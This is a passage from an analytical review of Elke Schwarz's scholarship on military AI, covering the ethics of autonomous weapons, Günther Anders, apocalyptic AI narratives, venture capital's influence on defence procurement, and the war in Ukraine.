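Heller was right to press this point, because Schwarz and Renic's essay never settles it. They call the comparison unproductive, then spend several pages arguing that machines would fail it. Those arguments are already becoming outdated, since AI has improved quickly and the limits they describe are partly technical. Heller's complaint that their view is not falsifiable is weaker. Nobody expects people who oppose torture on principle to name the data that would change their minds, because they are not making a prediction. But people who take a principled position do have to admit that a ban might sometimes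 do harm, and Schwarz and Renic do not quite do so.

*Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article in a human rights law journal, offers a better reply to Heller. It points out that the laws of war allow soldiers to kill legitimate targets but do not require them to. An enemy soldier who is asleep or bathing is usually a lawful target, but a person who sees him may still let him live. A machine that attacks every lawful target would comply fully with the law and might kill more people. Schwarz made a similar point in 2021, when she wrote that people in war can forgive or act on pity.

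Heller answered that compassion can also lead to bad outcomes, and that soldiers who bring compassion to war also bring anger. That may be true, but by his own standard it is an empirical question, and settling it would require figures for the lives soldiers chose to spare as well as for the errors they made. Until someone has both, Heller has shown that critics should stop assuming human soldiers are more humane, but not that legal compliance is the right way to measure humanity in war.

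### Ethics as calculation, responsibility as compliance

In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), an essay for the Nuffield Foundation, a British research charity, Schwarz criticised moral reasoning that relies on measurement. She argued that computing has changed what people expect ethics to do. Military planners weigh expected civilian deaths against the value of the target, and she thought some philosophers reason in much the same way. Her main example was the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. She objected that such puzzles turn people into variables and hide technology's role in the choice.

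Like her 2013 blog post, the essay is fairer to armed forces than to philosophers. Many people would divert the trolley to save five people but would not push a man off a bridge to save them. Philosophers have used that difference for decades as evidence that morality involves more than counting lives. Schwarz did acknowledge that Philippa Foot, who devised the original problem, never meant it to generate so much further work.

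Schwarz proposed replacing calculation with ethics as a practice between people, in which those who decide to kill "must wrestle with the weight of responsibility". She admitted that nobody has an easy answer to how many innocent people it is acceptable to kill in an attack. But a commander still has to choose, and wrestling with responsibility does not help the people killed if the choice is wrong. Her more practical advice was to restrict violence as far as possible and to ask more of the people involved.

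She applied the same idea to government policy in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026. Many "responsible AI" initiatives focus on designing and testing systems to comply with the laws of war. Schwarz called this work important but warned that it could hollow out the idea of responsibility, since "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". She traced the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and understood it as a relation in which one person answers to another. On this view, a ministry could document every test of a targeting system and still have nobody who answers to a victim's family.

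The Latin origin proves little, because the meanings of words often change. Compliance also has the advantage that outsiders can check it, unlike her richer idea. But the essay also raises a question that does not depend on etymology, which is whether what militaries are doing now is likely to produce "a more violent future". To answer it, Schwarz needs the kind of evidence about consequences that Heller asked for, although she would count wars started and lives spared as well as breaches of the law.

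Binding rules could help before that evidence is available, because a treaty can prohibit a type of weapon regardless of what its operators think or feel. The ICRC (March 2026) called for such rules and warned that armed forces were loosening the limits on where, and against what, they use autonomous weapons. The United Nations talks were moving slowly when Schwarz wrote about them in 2021. States meeting in Geneva have since agreed to start developing international rules but left open whether these would be legally binding, according to "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

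## Silicon Valley, defence investment and predictions of apocalypse: the fellowships since 2022

In an interview with Carnegie Council, Schwarz said she began thinking and writing about the technology industry's influence on war in 2018 and 2019. She had noticed words she associated with software companies, such as "agility" and "iteration", spreading in military circles, along with a new emphasis on speed and scale. She wanted to know who stood to benefit. This led her from studying weapons and their operators to studying the people who finance weapons and the stories they tell about the future. Two of her four fellowships since 2022 were about these stories, but her most detailed article is about defence investment.

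### Günther Anders and the limits of imagination

In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019), Schwarz drew on the philosopher Günther Anders to examine how people talk about AI. Anders (1902–1992), Hannah Arendt's first husband, campaigned against nuclear weapons and wrote to the Hiroshima pilot Claude Eatherly. His central claim was that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. *Against the Current* (2026) quotes a 1956 passage in which he wrote that people can bomb hundreds of thousands but cannot mourn them sufficiently or feel remorse.

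Anders called this the Promethean gap. He also wrote about "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel when they compare themselves with their own products and seem slow, imprecise and impossible to upgrade. Schwarz explained both ideas in *Technological Totalitarianism*, a later essay for the Political Theology Network. The shame gives people a reason to hand decisions to machines, and the gap keeps them from feeling responsible for what follows. An engineer who doubles the number of targets a program can propose in an hour sees a figure improve on a screen, but nothing in that work helps the engineer imagine twice as many deaths.

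Schwarz stressed that Anders blamed people as well as technology, since they could refuse to go along with it. In 2019 she proposed exercising moral imagination so that people do not lose their capacity for responsibility. This may not lead to restraint, because a planner who vividly imagines an enemy's drones over his own city may want more weapons. Companies that sell weapons encourage planners to imagine such attacks.

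### Four fellowships

Schwarz's first fellowship on these subjects began in October 2022 at CAPAS, the Heidelberg centre for apocalyptic studies. It ended in April 2023 according to Queen Mary University of London, but in March according to CAPAS's *Fellow 2022-2023 Elke Schwarz*. Schwarz wrote in *Whose Robo-Apocalypse is it anyways?* that she would first examine how stories of an AI apocalypse work in popular culture, the media and academia, and above all among experts. She would then ask how people gain and use power through these stories. During her stay at CAPAS she published two short pieces: a commentary on the film *The Terminator* in November 2022 and a discussion of death and apocalypse, written with six others, in February 2023.

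The Leverhulme Trust funded the next stage, "The Politics of Apocalyptic AI", from January to December 2024. Schwarz's fullest essay on the subject appeared in January 2025. Queen Mary also gave her an Impact Fellowship on the ethics of military AI for 2024/25. Her policy brief on defence investment would fit that fellowship, although the university does not explicitly connect the two.

Her latest fellowship is at DGAP, the foreign policy institute in Berlin. The British Academy's *Global Innovation Fellowships* lists her award of £149,991.76 in the 2025 round, under the heading "Security, Defence and Resilience". That heading covers topics from cyberattacks to new military technology, and the listing has no project title, so her exact subject is not public. The British Academy expected fellows to start by September 2026 and stay for a year. Her fellowship, for 2026/27, has probably begun,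 but there is no public confirmation. Before it ends, she has to write at least one policy paper of around 2,500 to 4,000 words.

### Who gains from predictions of apocalypse

In CAPAS's *In the Spotlight*, an interview from her time in Heidelberg, Schwarz asked what kind of power apocalyptic stories about technology produce, and how. *Conjuring the End* (Schwarz, 2025) gave her most developed answer and called such stories "techno-eschatology". Eschatology is the branch of theology concerned with death, judgement, heaven and hell. In the technological version, salvation or ruin comes from a machine, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). Schwarz described AGI as an attempt to create artificial consciousness, but most developers use the term to mean a system that can do the full range of human mental work.

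She found two groups telling these stories in Silicon Valley. Effective accelerationists want companies to develop and release technology without restraint. Her example was the investor Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists ethics and sustainability among the enemies of progress. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and many fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Schwarz thought both groups treat AI as something close to a god and have a lot of money at stake in it.

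Schwarz describes how a founder who claims to know the future can turn that claim into money. If enough people accept that AGI is inevitable, a company that promises to build it looks valuable long before it makes a profit. Investors then pay more for its shares, and the money buys influence over policy. Schwarz quoted Peter Thiel, co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, who advised that a great company is "a conspiracy to change the world". In October 2024 Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, held an "Apocalypse Ball" and invited both doomers and accelerationists.

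Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) made a similar argument in *Prophetic memory*, writing that the AI industry bases its power on prophecy at a time when many people are looking for guidance.

But a warning can be sincere and correct whoever profits from it. Anders spent much of his life warning that nuclear weapons could end humanity. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) describes preventing nuclear war as a task people must accomplish anew every day, forever. Arms manufacturers also made money from the fear of nuclear war, but that made Anders's warning no less correct. To dismiss a warning about AI, Schwarz would have to show what is wrong with the reasons behind it, and *Conjuring the End* hardly discusses those reasons.

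She also treats the two groups as more alike than they are. One wants governments to leave AI companies alone, while many in the other want strict limits, and a legislator has to choose between them. Telling the public that a product might kill everyone is a risky way to sell it, because it invites regulation. Some of the talk of powerful AI has also proved realistic. In her essay on Anders, Schwarz quoted Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's hope that AI would "prove unsolved mathematical theorems", and AI systems have since done so.

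At CAPAS, Schwarz did allow for some sincerity, describing visions of technological salvation as "expressions of vulnerability" as well as a route to power. Her argument is strongest against claims of inevitability. Governments can consider slowing down or stopping if a disaster is only possible, but if powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, the only question left is who builds it first. This view suits companies that are raising money. Schwarz had often met a military version of the inevitability claim, that a country must keep spending more on digital technology or lose a war with Russia or China.

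### Why venture capital needs speed and scale

In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), published in the journal *Finance and Society*, Schwarz argued that the way investors finance military start-ups affects how armed forces buy weapons and how they expect to fight. Venture capital firms raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals and invest it in many young companies, expecting a few very large successes to pay for the failures. They charge 2 to 3 per cent of the portfolio's value each year and keep 20 to 30 per cent of the gains. The gains come when a start-up sells shares to the public or a larger company buys it, typically within 10 to 12 years.

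Most of the investments do poorly. In *Unicorns for Uniforms*, Schwarz (2024) wrote that as many as 90 per cent of start-ups fail, and in the later article she cited an estimate that 6 per cent of deals produce 60 per cent of returns.

If a fund invests $10 million in each of ten start-ups and nine become worthless, the tenth investment has to grow to $100 million, ten times its cost, for the investors to get their money back. Most funds want at least three times their money, so the tenth investment has to reach $300 million, which means growing by about 40 per cent a year for ten years, before fees. If it only tripled in value, the fund would lose $70 million. Nobody knows at the start which company will succeed, so the managers have a reason to push all ten to grow that fast.

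Start-ups usually raise more money every 12 to 18 months, and each time they need a higher valuation. The valuation depends largely on what investors expect, so a convincing story can increase it before there are any profits. The investor Reid Hoffman called the resulting strategy "blitzscaling", putting speed ahead of efficiency even when the outcome is uncertain.

Defence was a poor fit for this model. The Pentagon could take two years to finalise a contract, and a start-up might run out of money by then. Large contractors also paid much less for start-ups, relative to their value, than buyers of software companies did. Schwarz concluded that investors who wanted Silicon Valley returns from defence had to change how their military customers operated.

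### Changing the customer

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is her most prominent example. In 2016 he began chairing a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation, and he later led a national commission on AI. In 2021 the commission called for faster military purchasing and "ubiquitous AI capabilities", in a report that mentioned China 604 times. Schmidt also had investments in military companies. Schwarz told Computer Weekly that he was not the whole problem, but that he and others had positioned themselves as "the 'knowers'" of AI.

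Schwarz also described lobbying on a larger scale. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $1 million on lobbying in 2023, and firms in the sector employed more than 50 former Pentagon officials. SpaceX sued the US Air Force in 2014 over contracts awarded without competition, and Palantir sued the Army in 2016 for shutting it out of a bidding process. Schwarz called both companies Thiel's ventures, which is misleading for SpaceX, because Elon Musk founded it and Thiel's firm is an investor.

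In her account, the sales pitch was that bureaucracy was holding the military back, the old contractors made the wrong weapons, and war with China might be close. Anduril, which makes autonomous systems, told investors that it would "save Western civilization" and make tens of billions of dollars a year.

Schwarz saw signs that the Pentagon was adopting Silicon Valley's approach. Its 2022 guide to prototypes recommended a "fail fast, fail cheap" approach, and its Replicator programme aimed to acquire thousands of small autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. Officials also made more use of contracts that avoid the normal purchasing rules. These contracts are quicker but come with less oversight. In 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, told an Andreessen Horowitz event that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", but made an exception for the law and the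 Constitution.

Schwarz thought military norms were at risk because she expected the new culture to make fielding faulty software more acceptable. A company can fix a faulty music app in the next update, but faulty targeting software may kill people before it is fixed. She also worried that promises of perfect information would encourage governments to watch more of the world, and that an industry in need of rapid growth would benefit greatly from war or the prospect of it.

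### How strong the evidence is

Schwarz's figures show that American venture capital investment in defence start-ups rose from $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022. Most of her other evidence comes from official documents, company marketing, press reports and earlier research on venture capital. It shows that investors and officials came to use the same language, and that some purchasing rules changed.

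It does not show that officers now accept more risk to civilians, and Schwarz wrote only of "potentially significant" effects. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The Pentagon set up its own unit to work with start-ups in 2015, before most of this money arrived, so officials may already have wanted what the investors were selling. The large contractors have also lobbied and hired former officials for decades. To show that venture capital makes things worse, someone would need to compare how often weapons from start-ups and from older contractors fail, and how many civilians they harm.

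Schwarz conceded in *Unicorns for Uniforms* that venture capital was still "small fries" compared with the whole defence market, but she thought it had disproportionate influence. This is plausible, since a small group of investors can change purchasing rules that apply to everyone.

### Competition, Ukraine and British policy

Defenders of the new companies can use some of her evidence against her. Five large contractors had dominated American defence sales for years. SpaceX dropped its case once the Air Force opened the work to competition, and a judge ruled for Palantir. Both cases look like outsiders breaking into a closed market, and taxpayers might well benefit.

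Schwarz would answer that the investors are hoping for a new monopoly. Palantir told prospective shareholders in 2020 that it wanted to become "the central operating system for all US defense programs". She warned that if governments gave up their rights to the software they paid for, a supplier could charge whatever it liked for services those governments could no longer do without. This is a better argument for improving the contracts than for keeping the companies out.

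Ukraine is the harder case for her. In her Carnegie Council interview, she accepted that drones and other new technology had helped the country hold off a much stronger enemy, but said this was mostly because Ukraine lacked other weapons. She told Whittaker, in *Elke Schwartz*, a magazine interview whose title misspells her name, that it would be misguided to infer that drones matter more than other weapons. Her reasons were that bad weather and unstable networks can stop drones working, countermeasures are improving, and drones go out of date too quickly to stockpile. Even if she is right, drones would still be useful to Ukrainian forces short of artillery shells.

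In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, Schwarz (2026) examined how the war in Ukraine benefits investors. The Darkstar initiative connects start-ups with Ukrainian brigades that can test the start-ups' weapons in combat, and a successful test raises a company's valuation. Under another scheme, Brave1, soldiers earn points towards new weapons, with 40 for destroying a tank and about a dozen for killing a Russian soldier. Schwarz observed that investors depend on the war for their returns, whereas Ukrainians want it to end even though they need the weapons and their financing.

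The last part of this goes too far. In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, she had argued that investors can profit from a plausible crisis whether or not it happens, because they may sell their shares beforehand. If so, fear of war may be enough for them to profit. Combat testing gives some companies an interest in actual fighting, but she has not shown that investors prolonged the war in Ukraine, which began with a Russian invasion.

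She thinks European governments are using Ukraine's needs to justify copying American practice. Phenomenal World (2026) reported that venture capital investment in European defence rose by around 130 per cent in 2025. Schwarz said that Britain's Labour government was "very much falling for" the ideas of military technology companies. She called its aim of making the British Army "10x more lethal" meaningless and disturbing, and traced the "10x" to investors' jargon that Thiel had popularised. She has also written articles criticising the government's general AI plan and, in June 2025, its plans for defence AI, which she thought put the military's ethical and legal integrity at risk.

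Her advice to officials is milder than this language suggests. Her policy brief, *Beware the Hype*, accepted that the international situation called for new thinking about defence, but warned against an "uncritical embrace" of venture capital. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* had also allowed that armed forces might benefit from more agility, and that some autonomy might give them an advantage in combat. A defence ministry could follow this advice and still buy from start-ups, as long as it kept control of the software and let someone other than the seller decide when a weapon was ready.
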